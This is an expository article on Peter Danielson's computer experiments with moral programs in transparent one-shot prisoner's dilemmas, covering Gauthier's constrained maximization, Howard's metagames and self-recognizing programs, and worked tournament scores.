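# Moral programs in transparent prisoner's dilemmas: Peter Danielson's artificial morality and related computer experiments

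## The prisoner's dilemma and Gauthier's case for constrained maximization

A prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Moral philosophers care about it because it is a simple case of conflict between self-interest and the common good. In the early 1990s the Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson wrote players for this game as computer programs, let each program read the code of the others, and ran them against one another to find out whether moral players could earn more than amoral ones. He was testing the theory of David Gauthier, who had argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational person who cares only about her own ends would still choose to become someone who cooperates with other cooperators.

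The familiar story behind the game, due to the mathematician Albert Tucker, has two arrested robbers in separate cells, each free to confess or keep silent. Whatever the partner does, confessing helps the one who confesses, and both do worse if both confess than if both keep quiet. A story about trade brings out the structure more cleanly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap and would rather have a red one, while Rose has a red cap and would rather have a blue one. Each can keep the cap or hand it over. Suppose each of them values the cap already in hand at 1, the other's cap at 2 and the pair at 3, with 0 for going bareheaded. Handing over is cooperating, keeping is defecting, and one player's payoffs look like this:

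| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | 3 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

If Rose hands over her cap, Bill gets 3 by keeping his and 2 by giving it away. If Rose keeps hers, he gets 1 by keeping his and 0 by giving it away. Keeping his cap earns Bill one more point either way, so he doesn't need to guess what Rose will do, or even know what she wants. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Rose can reason the same way, and then each of them gets 1 when both could have had 2. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither player could gain by changing alone.

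A player who cooperates here lowers her own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Each player therefore gains at least as much from the other's cooperation as she loses by her own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a property of this kind led Gauthier to give the game a central place in moral philosophy.

Promising to swap does not change the payoffs, so Bill and Rose each still do one point better by keeping the cap. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes proposed a sovereign who punishes people for breaking their word. A fine of 2 on every defection would be enough here. Keeping the cap would then bring 1 or −1, while giving it up would bring 2 or 0, so cooperation would dominate. But the fine would change Bill's payoffs without changing his character, since he would still do whatever gives him the highest payoff at the time.

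### Repeated play and tit for tat

Repeating the game can change which choice benefits a player most, even without a sovereign. When Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first tried the game out at the RAND Corporation in early 1950, they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The two did not defect every time. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, pointed out that the experiment left open what would be rational in a single play.

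In a one-shot game the players meet only once. In a repeated game each can answer a defection by defecting in a later round, which gives the other a reason to cooperate. Under the usual assumptions of game theory, that reason disappears if both know how many rounds there will be. Both defect in the last round because a defection there can't be answered. Nothing they do in the round before can affect the last, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The reason to cooperate remains if the players never know which round is the last, for example because after each one there is some fixed chance of another.

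Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, made this version famous in the early 1980s. He invited game theorists to submit programs, and every program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, scored highest. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod gave the sixty-three entrants to a second tournament the results of the first, and tit for tat won again. He attributed this to four traits: it never defects first, it retaliates, it cooperates again once the other player does, and it is easy to read. Tit for tat has done less well since. In the tournament that most closely copied Axelrod's, some twenty years later, it came fourteenth out of fifty. A program's score depends heavily on which other programs enter.

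With the payoffs above, a player who defects once against tit for tat and then returns to cooperating gets 3 and then 0, while steady cooperation would have brought 2 and 2. The defector gains one point in the first round and loses two in the next, if there is one. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff when the chance of another round is above one half.

Tit for tat cooperates only as an investment in later rounds, so neither Gauthier nor Danielson would count it as a moral player. Gauthier calls an agent that makes whichever move gives it the highest payoff at the moment of choice a *straightforward maximizer*. Such an agent also cooperates with tit for tat when another round is likely, but only as long as the future is worth more than the extra point from defecting. Someone watching a long run of mutual cooperation could not tell from the moves alone whether the players had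 scruples or were only calculating their own gain. Gauthier's new theory was not needed to show that this kind of prudence is rational.

In a one-shot dilemma, a player who passes up the extra point from defecting gets nothing back for it later, so the choice reflects a moral constraint rather than prudence. The one-shot game is therefore the place to test a claim about morality, but the test is much harder to pass because the players have no history to respond to. To treat cooperators and defectors differently, they need to know something about each other before anyone moves.

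### Straightforward and constrained maximizers

According to the standard theory, defecting is always the rational move in a one-shot dilemma. Gauthier asked instead which *disposition* it would be rational to have, where a disposition is a settled way of choosing that an agent brings to its games.

Gauthier compared the straightforward maximizer, who defects in every one-shot dilemma for the reasons Bill and Rose went through, with the *constrained maximizer*, who is disposed to cooperate with those she expects to cooperate, even when she would get more by defecting. His full definition uses the idea of a joint strategy, a plan that gives every player a part. In *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, the economist Robert Sugden describes a constrained maximizer as someone who does her part in the plan the players would have agreed on if they could have bargained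 rationally, provided she has assurance that the others will do theirs. Gauthier spent a good deal of his book on what rational bargainers would agree to and why the result is fair. In a symmetrical dilemma this hardly matters, since the obvious bargain is that both cooperate and each gets 2 instead of 1.

Because of the proviso about assurance, a constrained maximizer defects against anyone she expects to defect. Her constraint shows only when she meets another cooperator and accepts a payoff of 2 instead of the 3 she could have had by defecting. Duncan MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, collects passages in which Gauthier insists that this is a true sacrifice at the moment of choice. In one, he writes that constrained maximization "is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise".

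Gauthier argues that a rational agent can have reason to adopt a disposition that makes her pass up gains, because choosing a disposition is itself a decision, to be made like any other by expected payoff. She takes everyone else's dispositions as fixed, works out her expected payoff from each of her two options, and picks the better one. Sugden quotes Gauthier as calling this choice "a heuristic device", a way of expressing the requirement that a rational disposition should maximize the agent's payoff. Gauthier did not suppose that people literally choose their dispositions this way.

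Everything then turns on what other people can see. Gauthier first assumed that the players are transparent: each player's way of deciding is fully visible to the others before they move. According to the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, Gauthier staged a competition between two arguments about which disposition is best for such agents, and rejected the first. With the payoffs used here the first goes roughly as follows. Let q be the chance that the other player is ready to cooperate. A straightforward maximizer gets 3 if the other cooperates and 1 if not, so she can expect

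3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q.

A constrained maximizer matches what the other does, getting 2 from a cooperator and 1 from a defector, so she can expect

2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q.

Straightforward maximization comes out ahead by q, and this is just the case for defection over again, one level up.

The mistake is in using the same q on both lines. Whether a constrained maximizer is ready to cooperate with someone depends on what kind of agent she sees in front of her. If she sees a straightforward maximizer, she defects. So the straightforward maximizer never gets near the 3. Her chance of meeting cooperation, in a world that contains only these two types, is zero, and her expected payoff is 1. For the constrained maximizer nothing changes, and q is now simply the share of constrained maximizers among the people she might meet. Laid out by pairs, one player's payoffs are these:

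| Own disposition | Against a straightforward maximizer | Against a constrained maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| **Straightforward** | 1 | 1 |
| **Constrained** | 1 | 2 |

If a tenth of a population are constrained maximizers, a newcomer can expect a payoff of 1.1 by becoming one and 1 otherwise. If half are, the expected payoffs are 1.5 and 1. If none are, the two dispositions do equally well. Under full transparency, then, constrained maximization is never worse than the other disposition and is sometimes better, even though defection dominates cooperation as a move.

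This is Gauthier's reply to Hobbes's Foole, who agrees that it is rational to make a bargain but asks why it is rational to keep it. The Foole is right that breaking his word would benefit him if his partner were about to keep hers. But he overlooks that in a world of transparent people, any partner would see that he intends to break his word and would not keep hers.

Gauthier's argument needs a further premise, that if a disposition is rational to have, the acts that come from it are rational too. MacIntosh, among others, objects that an agent who could drop the disposition once it had won the other player's cooperation would have every reason to do so. Transparency is also a strong assumption, and nobody thinks that human beings meet it. Gauthier extended the argument to partly visible, or "translucent", agents, but Sugden notes that constrained maximization then wins only if people recognize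 one another's dispositions accurately enough and enough of them are already constrained maximizers.

A third gap, less often noticed, is that the tables include only two kinds of player. If we add a player who cooperates with everybody, a straightforward maximizer can get 3 from each encounter with that player, while a constrained maximizer, as Gauthier describes the disposition, gets 2. Whether constrained maximization is the best disposition or only the better of these two depends on which other players are present, and Gauthier's comparison doesn't address that.

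### Danielson's *Artificial Morality*

Danielson taught philosophy at the University of British Columbia and was a research fellow at its Centre for Applied Ethics. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he took Gauthier's side in the dispute over whether the standard theory of rational choice has room for moral constraint. He defended that position by writing programs he called moral robots and entering them against amoral competitors in a tournament of games. Soon after the book came out, the legal theorist Philipps likened the approach to the young field of artificial life, in which simulated creatures adapt to a simulated world, and thought some of the principles Danielson was investigating already extended into legal argument.

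Danielson wanted to justify morality without using moral premises, which he called *fundamental* justification. Such a justification has to work even on someone who does not care about fairness, so he assumed agents that want only the best outcome for themselves. He did not believe that people are like this, but chose the assumption because it is the hardest case for cooperation. He thought that what distinguishes moral agents is that they constrain the pursuit of their own interest, and he claimed that agents with this constraint can solve social problems that agents without it cannot. One can test this claim by building a world with a social problem in it and seeing which agents do better. Danielson acknowledged that he did not answer the question of why one should be rational in the first place.

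Gauthier had made his case in prose and algebra. One advantage of using computer programs is that they can be made transparent to each other. People reveal their dispositions only in part, but a program can be fully visible to another program that has access to its code, so Danielson could study Gauthier's idealized case without pretending that people are fully transparent.

A more serious reason is that a disposition that sounds clear in English may not specify a way of acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two simple examples. If one transparent player resolves to do whatever the other does, and the other resolves to do the opposite, no pair of moves lets both carry out their resolutions. If both resolve to copy, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit, and the resolutions give no basis for choosing between them. Constrained maximization has the same problem. When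 two people each say "I will cooperate if you would cooperate with me", this does not settle what either of them does, and Gauthier simply enters a 2 in that cell of his tables. A programmer can't fill in the result this way, because the program itself must produce a move when it meets its twin, and it may fail to.

The tournament also allowed more than two kinds of player, since anyone can write a new disposition as a program and test it against the rest. Danielson entered a version of constrained maximization, which he called the conditional cooperator, alongside unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. He also added his own design, the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with players who would answer defection with defection. It therefore defects against unconditional cooperators, earning the full payoff of 3.

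## How one program can condition its move on another program's code

A program is a set of instructions but also a piece of text, so one program can take another as input. In a transparent one-shot dilemma, each player receives the other's code before it moves, and the obvious way to use that code is to run it. Player A runs a copy of player B, giving it A's own code as the opponent's, and then chooses its move based on the copy's move.

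Simulation works against an unconditional defector, which ignores its input and defects at once, so A can respond. But if B also simulates its opponent, A's simulation of B starts a simulation of A, which starts another simulation of B, and so on without end. None of these simulations ever produces a move. J. V. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, described this regress and concluded that a tournament of such players needs a rule forcing every program to answer within a fixed time or number of steps. Even with such a limit, the programmer still has to decide which move the program makes when time runs out.

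Reading code matters because it lets B's author make B's move depend on what kind of program A is. A's author can then affect B's move by writing A differently. Correctly predicting B's move gives A no reason to cooperate, because defection still dominates.

The two simple resolutions met earlier, copying the other's move and doing the opposite, pair up like this on paper:

| Pairing | Pairs of moves that satisfy both rules |
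|---|---|
| Copier and copier | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Opposer and opposer | One cooperates and the other defects, either way round |
| Copier and opposer | None |

If the programmer implements the rules by simulation, all three pairings loop forever. Two copiers could get 2 points each by cooperating, but they never move. A pair of programs that cannot determine their moves is an *incoherent pairing*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the outcome of such a pairing depends on how the programs are implemented, so to succeed, a program must first be able to move against a variety of others, including its own copies.

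Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, sees no such difficulty when two constrained maximizers meet, because each can cooperate first knowing that the other will follow. This reasoning is sensible for people who can take turns, but in a simultaneous game nobody goes first, and a programmer who wants the two programs to reason this way must write that reasoning into them.

### Nigel Howard's hierarchy of games

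The game theorist Nigel Howard was probably the first to study such conditional strategies systematically. His method is unrelated to that of J. V. Howard's programs. In 1971 he avoided the regress by building games in levels, where only one player at a time can respond to the other's strategy.

The first level is the ordinary dilemma between two players, Row and Column. At the second level Row still picks a move, while Column picks a policy that assigns a reply to each of Row's moves. There are four such policies. With the usual payoffs, Row's first and Column's second, the game looks like this:

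| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Imitate | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

If Column imitates, Row does best to cooperate, and both get 2. But if Row cooperates, Column does better to switch to "always defect" and get 3. The only equilibrium is still for Row to defect and Column to always defect.

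At the third level, Row can respond to Column's policy. Row's strategy is a function that assigns a move to each of the four policies, so there are sixteen possible strategies. This doesn't create a loop, because Row's function first takes Column's policy and returns Row's move, and Column's policy then takes that move and returns Column's reply.

Suppose Row's function is to cooperate with an imitator and defect against everything else. Column's options are then:

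| Column's policy | Row's move | Column's move | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| Always cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| Do the opposite | Defect | Cooperate | 0 |

Column does best by imitating. Row can't improve either, because if Row defects, an imitator defects too, and Row gets 1 instead of 2. So mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the third-level game, and an equilibrium with the same payoffs exists at every level above it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

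Row's function here is in effect Danielson's reciprocal cooperation, since it cooperates only with a player who would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. If Row also cooperated with unconditional cooperators, as a constrained maximizer would, the two strategies would still be in equilibrium, because Column could not do better than imitate and Row could not do better against an imitator.

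Philipps uses the same kind of hierarchy to compare the two designs. Gauthier's rule depends only on the other player's expected move, so it is one of four possible rules. Danielson's rule depends on the rule that produces the move, so it is one of sixteen at the next level. The level above that has 65,536 rules, including some for punishing or rewarding players who use Danielson's.

The hierarchy is consistent because it gives the players different roles. One imitates and the other inspects, but the theory doesn't specify which player does which, or at what level the two should play. Two copies of the same program cannot take different roles unless something outside their code assigns them. Nigel Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames*, called his solution descriptive rather than normative. It shows that cooperation is an equilibrium of a larger game, but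 not that a player should cooperate.

A person who announces a conditional strategy may drop it when the time comes to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conditional strategies are therefore more convincing as designs for agents than as moves by players. A program can't drop its conditional rule in this way, because the rule is part of the program.

### A program that recognizes its own text

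J. V. Howard, at the London School of Economics, started from an argument Anatol Rapoport made in 1966. Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same situation will reach the same decision, just as two good students will get the same answer to a sum. Column will decide whatever Row decides, so Row should cooperate and get 2 rather than defect and get 1. Howard found this argument unusual and wanted to avoid questions of free will and backward causation, so he replaced the rational individuals with computer programs and dropped the assumption of rationality.

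In Howard's imaginary tournament, the players never recognize one another as individuals, but each receives the other's program and can tell what type it is facing. Howard credited the idea of recognizing types to the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a number that encodes a text, in this case a program.

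Howard's MIRROR program cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It compares the two texts without simulating the opponent, and since comparing finite texts always finishes, it reaches a move against every opponent, including a copy of itself.

Each author enters several copies of a program, and every player meets every other exactly once. Suppose the field consists of five unconditional defectors and five MIRRORs. Each player then has nine games:

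| | Games against defectors | Games against MIRRORs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defector** | 4 × 1 | 5 × 1 | 9 |
| **MIRROR** | 5 × 1 | 4 × 2 | 13 |

A defector gets the punishment payoff from every program it plays. A MIRROR gets the same payoff from defectors and one point more from each of its four copies. In general, if there are *m* MIRRORs and the rest are defectors, each MIRROR finishes *m* − 1 points ahead of each defector. A lone MIRROR ties with the defectors, and two are enough to beat them. When every program is a MIRROR, every game ends in cooperation, and a small group of invading programs can't exploit the population.

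This depends on a program being able to recognize its own text. A program can't store a complete copy of itself for comparison, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. It can instead store only part of its text and use that part twice.

Let X be a set of instructions. The complete program consists of X followed by X again in quotation marks. The instructions in X make the program check that the opponent's text begins with exactly the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. Only an exact copy of the program passes both checks. The quoted passage doesn't need to contain a further quotation, because the program reconstructs its full text from that passage.

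Howard printed a working thirty-seven-line version of the recognizer in a dialect of BASIC. The first eighteen lines are instructions, the next eighteen hold the same instructions as stored data, each preceded by the word DATA, and the last line marks the end. The program reads its opponent line by line and goes through the stored data twice. On the first pass it compares the opponent's lines with the stored instructions, and on the second with the same instructions preceded by DATA. If any line doesn't match, it prints "Different Program".

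As his paper was going to press, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had independently established the result and applied it to the prisoner's dilemma in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*.

One may object that two identical programs are a single player, so no dilemma arises between them. Howard replied that a more sophisticated version could compare only the subroutine that each program uses for the prisoner's dilemma. The two programs could then differ in everything else, like relatives who share one gene. He also noted that one could write two different programs, P and Q, that recognize each other and cooperate, while neither recognizes itself. The subroutine version is harder to write, however, because it has to establish which routine the opponent will use, and the opponent's code may contain a matching routine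 that never runs.

Biologists have considered a gene that gives its bearers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and also makes them altruistic towards others with green beards. A mutant with the beard but not the altruism would exploit them. MIRROR's exact matching avoids this kind of fraud because it checks the program that produces the behaviour, rather than a separate label that could be counterfeited.

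This exactness is also the program's chief weakness. If someone adds a few spaces to one line and changes the stored data to match, the new program still recognizes itself, but it and the original will always defect against each other, even though they don't differ in substance. Howard remarked that cooperation within a type, and hostility between types that differ only minutely, is "scarcely unknown in the real world." He thought it was a genuine problem how to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without letting some of them exploit the program.

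Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, addressed this problem with a "kinship-recognizing" program, which can recognize similar programs as well as exact copies and so can cooperate with more programs. The definition seems circular, because a kinship-recognizing program is one that recognizes its opponent as kinship-recognizing too. Nakayama proved that such a program exists by using a recursion theorem, a result in computability theory that allows this kind of self-reference. But the proof takes the relation of kinship between programs as given, and someone must still choose a relation that includes harmless variants and excludes exploiters.

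### Faster programs that forecast slower ones

Simulation can work if one program has more computing time than the other. J. V. Howard imagined "superior" programs on fast computers and "inferior" ones on slow computers. A superior program could always work out how an inferior one would play and then make the same move, a strategy he called TAT-FOR-TAT.

This strategy matches an inferior program's move, so the inferior program gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Howard compared the situation to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about whether to take into account that a reliable predictor has already anticipated one's choice. By the dominance argument, the inferior program should still defect, but it would then get 1 instead of 2.

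Programmers who have a listing of the superior program can write inferior programs that cooperate with it and with exact copies of themselves, and defect otherwise. Suppose ten players meet, two of them superior and four of each of two inferior types, and the superior programs also recognize each other. A superior program cooperates in all nine of its games and scores 18. An inferior one gets 4 points from the two superior programs, 6 from its three copies and 4 from the four inferior programs of the other type, for a total of 14. The superior programs do best without exploiting anybody, because every type cooperates with them while the two inferior types defect against each other.

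There is no fastest program, however. Howard considered a rule that lets a program run for any length of time, provided that it always stops eventually. Under this rule, one could write a program that simulates the first *N* steps of its opponent, then copies the predicted move, or defects if the opponent has not finished. A program with a larger *N* can predict those with a smaller *N*, so for any program there is another that can predict its moves. Two such programs with the same *N* each take more than *N* steps, so neither can predict the other and both defect, unless their author has also given them a way to recognize each other.

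### Danielson's players in Prolog

MIRROR treats an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and a copy of itself with slightly different spacing the same way. Danielson needed programs that respond to how the other player would behave, because Gauthier's theory is about dispositions, not the text of a program. Danielson's agents could include lines that let other programs read and execute them, and he did not restrict them in advance to any level of Nigel Howard's hierarchy.

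Danielson wrote his players in Prolog (short for "programming in logic"). A Prolog programmer writes down facts and rules, and a built-in theorem prover works out what follows from them. *SophoLab*, Wiegel's 2007 doctoral thesis on experiments in computational philosophy, explains that a moral player's definition serves as a set of premises, and its move is the conclusion Prolog derives from them. This appeals to philosophers because they can run an argument about what a disposition implies. The critical notice *Rational Choice for Machines* (1997) quotes Danielson as writing that Prolog went a remarkable way towards "the automatic argument testing machine", though he also noted the language's limits in the same passage.

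Danielson began with an extended game, in which one player moves first and the other replies knowing that move. Each player therefore needs two rules, one for opening and one for replying. An unconditional cooperator opens with cooperation against anyone and replies with cooperation to any move. To run a game, one queries Prolog for the value of an unknown. If the unknown is one unconditional cooperator's opening move against another, Prolog returns "cooperate".

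The conditional cooperator's rule for opening has to refer to the other player's code. In paraphrase:

> Open with cooperation if the other player's rule for replying outputs cooperation when I cooperate. Otherwise, open with defection.

To apply this rule, Prolog runs the other player's reply rule with "cooperate" filled in as the first move. An unconditional cooperator's rule returns cooperation, an unconditional defector's returns defection, and the conditional cooperator opens with the same move. When the conditional cooperator moves second, it can see the first move and copy it. When two conditional cooperators meet, the first mover checks how the other would reply. This check doesn't loop, because the reply depends only on the move already supplied.

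Wiegel explains that Danielson made this power to execute another player's rules depend on permission. A player may grant or withhold the right to examine its decision function, so a programmer can choose whether to make a program transparent.

In the simultaneous game, which is the prisoner's dilemma proper, the same method broke down. Neither player has a move to reply to, so each conditional cooperator executes the other's decision function, which in turn executes the first one's. Prolog loops forever and never returns a move. The two versions have the same payoffs and look alike on paper, but a disposition that works in one produces no move in the other. Wiegel considers this a good example of what implementation adds to a theory, since the problem became clear only when the experiment stalled.

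Danielson fixed this by having the conditional cooperator inspect the other program's decision function instead of running it. Inspecting a function, like comparing texts in MIRROR, can finish even when running it would not. With this change the conditional cooperator could play against a copy of itself, and its scores in the simultaneous game matched those in the extended one.

Philipps objects that a Prolog program runs but "cannot be grasped intuitively", whereas a table of rules shows at a glance how many levels a rule involves and whether it covers every case. He also objects that undecided pairings are part of the problem itself, and that it would be wrong to avoid them with an elegant program. He would rather settle them openly, by having two players with the same rule cooperate by default when the rule leaves their moves undetermined, and he notes that Danielson had already proposed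 a more restricted rule of this kind. This second disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Danielson also adds to Gauthier's definition, which does not produce a move on its own, and anyone who reads the code can see where he does so.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson's repaired program only approximates constrained maximization, and its pairings with some opponents are still incoherent. It cooperates with its twin and with unconditional cooperators, and defects against unconditional defectors. When a pairing is coherent, the program seems guaranteed at least the punishment payoff of 1.

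## Which programs did well in Danielson's tournament

In *The Visible Hand of Morality*, Danielson (1988) reviewed Gauthier's book and claimed that reciprocal cooperation solves the prisoner's dilemma. He already had working Prolog players and offered readers a tutorial by email, but he had not yet run a tournament. He admitted that his claim had yet to be tested against "the unexpected deviousness that a tournament brings out", and asked willing participants to contact him.

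A program that can produce a move may still earn less than its rivals, and how well it does depends on who they are.

Danielson adapted Axelrod's format for the tournament in *Artificial Morality*. He wrote the programs by hand, put equal numbers of each type into a small population, and paired every program with every other and with a copy of itself. A program's score was the sum of its payoffs. *Rational Choice for Machines* quotes Danielson's defence of studying games played only once: "if one-shot games did not exist, moral theorists would need to invent them."

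### The rules of the two cooperators

The conditional cooperator cooperates if the other player would cooperate in return, and otherwise defects. The reciprocal cooperator cooperates if the other player would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, and otherwise defects.

Unconditional cooperation is the only one of Nigel Howard's four policies that gets different results on the two tests. It passes the first but fails the second because it answers defection with cooperation.

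Philipps illustrates the difference with two merchants. The conditional cooperator is like a merchant who always sells at an adequate price but doesn't give his goods away. The reciprocal cooperator is like one who sells at that price only to customers who bargain for it, and charges the rest more.

Danielson added the second test because the conditional cooperator sometimes gives up a point for nothing. When it meets an imitator, its cooperation brings about the imitator's, so it gets 2, whereas trying for 3 would have left it with 1. When it meets an unconditional cooperator, which would have cooperated anyway, it still accepts 2, although it could have had 3 at no risk. If constraint is rational only because it secures the cooperation of others, this constraint has no justification in Gauthier's own terms.

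Danielson credited the reciprocal rule to Nigel Howard, whose hierarchy of games contains it. But he rejected Howard's use of different roles for the two players, agreeing with an objection by the philosopher Jon Elster. In Danielson's version, any player can use the rule against any other, including one with the same rule.

The conditional cooperator is Danielson's translation of Gauthier's constrained maximizer. One difference is that it leaves out the rational bargain that Gauthier's agents are supposed to honour. Danielson wrote that he wanted to isolate the component that matches a player's behaviour to the other player's strategy. The program includes no standard of fairness, and it doesn't need one in a dilemma with a single cooperative outcome.

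*Rational Choice for Machines* mentions a harder case, the "divisible" prisoner's dilemma, in which several cooperative outcomes would benefit both players and they must select one. For example, two people might be able to produce a surplus together but still have to agree how to split it. A program that can only check whether the other player would cooperate cannot choose between splits. Success in the simple game therefore supports Gauthier's account of keeping agreements, but not his account of which agreements people should make.

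The other difference is who counts as a partner. Gauthier's disposition is to cooperate with anyone one expects to cooperate, including unconditional cooperators. People often state it more narrowly. The sociologist Shepley Orr (2000), in a review of *Modeling Rationality, Morality and Evolution*, a later collection that Danielson edited, describes a conditional cooperator as someone who cooperates on recognizing "a fellow conditional co-operator". Taken literally, that wording excludes unconditional cooperators, so an agent following it would treat them as the reciprocal cooperator does.

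The usual verbal definitions of a conditional cooperator are unclear on the point where Danielson and Gauthier came to disagree. The wording makes no difference as long as the only alternative is a straightforward maximizer. The narrower definition is also circular, since a player has to know whether the other player is a conditional cooperator to find out whether it is one itself. Danielson's program avoids this circularity by testing how the other player would respond, whatever its type.

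### Scores in a field of four

The simplest tournament that distinguishes all these rules has one unconditional cooperator, one unconditional defector, one conditional cooperator and one reciprocal cooperator. The scores below are an illustration based on the rules and the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, not Danielson's data. Each row shows the payoffs of the program named at the left.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Total |
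|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The 2 in the bottom right-hand corner depends on two reciprocal cooperators cooperating with each other, which takes some extra programming. If they defected instead, the reciprocal cooperator would tie with the conditional cooperator at 7.

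The defector earns 3 only against the unconditional cooperator and gets the punishment payoff against every other program, including its own copy. The conditional cooperator never earns 3, but it earns 2 with each of three partners. The reciprocal cooperator earns 2 with two of those partners and 3 by exploiting the third, the unconditional cooperator.

If we remove the unconditional cooperator, the two conditional designs score 5 each and the defector scores 3. The reciprocal cooperator's second test then makes no difference, because no remaining program passes the first test and fails the second. For the same reason, Gauthier's comparison of two types could not have shown any advantage in reciprocal cooperation.

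The size of the advantage is easy to work out. The two designs get the same payoff from every opponent except the unconditional cooperator, from whom the reciprocal cooperator gets T and the conditional cooperator gets R. If *u* is the share of unconditional cooperators in the population, the reciprocal cooperator's average lead per game is

*u*(T − R).

In the field of four, this lead is a quarter of a point per game, and it comes entirely from exploiting unconditional cooperators. The reciprocal cooperator is no better at cooperating with conditional players or at protecting itself from defectors.

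A similar calculation compares the conditional cooperator with the defector. Let *v* be the combined share of conditional and reciprocal cooperators. The conditional cooperator gains R − P over the defector in each game against one of these, and loses T − R in each game against an unconditional cooperator. Its average lead over the defector is therefore

*v*(R − P) − *u*(T − R).

With the usual payoffs this difference is *v* − *u*, so the conditional cooperator beats the defector only if the two conditional designs together outnumber the unconditional cooperators. The reciprocal cooperator exploits unconditional cooperators as fully as the defector does, so its lead over the defector is *v*(R − P), which is positive whenever it meets at least one conditional player, including a copy of itself.

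Viminitz's *No Place to Hide* (1996) sums up Danielson's position as the view that nice players finish first, though not necessarily the nicest. The ranking in the table fits this, with the unconditional cooperator last and the reciprocal cooperator ahead of the more generous conditional one. Axelrod, however, calls a player "nice" if it is never the first to defect. The reciprocal cooperator is not nice in that sense, because it defects against the unconditional cooperator, which never defects. The highest-ranked program that meets Axelrod's definition is the conditional cooperator, in second place.

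Viminitz also says that Danielson and Gauthier agree that straightforward maximizers do considerably worse than virtually any kind of constrained maximizer. The table doesn't support so strong a claim. The conditional cooperator is only one point ahead of the defector, and only because the totals include games that programs play against their own copies. Without those games, the unconditional cooperator scores 2, the defector and the conditional cooperator score 5 each, and the reciprocal cooperator scores 6.

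A good reason to count games against copies is that a disposition people could recommend to everyone has to work when everyone has it. A tournament in which each design appears only once and never plays itself doesn't test this. Populations with several programs of each type include games between copies anyway. With two programs of each type, and no program playing itself, the conditional cooperator scores 12 and the defector 11.

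### Other fields and other payoffs

With only four entrants in the tournament, adding a couple of unconditional cooperators changes the order. In the following totals, there is still one program of each other type, and every program plays a copy of itself.

| Unconditional cooperators in the field | Each unconditional cooperator | Defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
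| 0 | – | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 11 | 14 |

Each additional unconditional cooperator adds 3 points to the scores of the defector and the reciprocal cooperator, but only 2 to the conditional cooperator's. With two unconditional cooperators, the conditional cooperator ties with the defector, and with three it falls behind. Gauthier's disposition can thus lose to plain defection even under full transparency if there are enough unconditional cooperators to exploit. The reciprocal cooperator stays 2 points ahead of the defector in every row.

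The size of the gains from cooperation also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy generalizes the story about Bill and Rose so that each values the other's cap at *k* times their own. If their own cap is worth 1, then P is 1, R is *k*, T is 1 + *k* and S is 0. Setting *k* to 2 gives the usual payoffs.

In this game T − R is always 1, while R − P is *k* − 1. As *k* falls towards 1, the caps become nearly equal in value and the players gain less from a swap, but the gain from stealing a second cap stays the same. With one program of each type, the conditional cooperator and the defector tie at 5.5 when *k* is 1.5. When *k* is 1.2, the defector scores 5.2 and the conditional cooperator only 4.6. The reciprocal cooperator still comes first, with 5.6, but almost all of its lead over the conditional cooperator now seems to come from stealing, as the defector's does. Cooperating with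 the other conditional players puts it only 0.4 ahead of the defector.

In the payoff table, the reciprocal cooperator scores at least as high against each of the four programs as any other program does. So in a population made up of these four types, in any proportions, none of the other three would do better.

But this holds only for these four types. According to Orr, an essay by Burkholder in the later collection defends a theorem of Axelrod's that no kind of player does best regardless of what the others are like. The theorem concerns repeated games, but the same is true here once we allow a wider range of programs.

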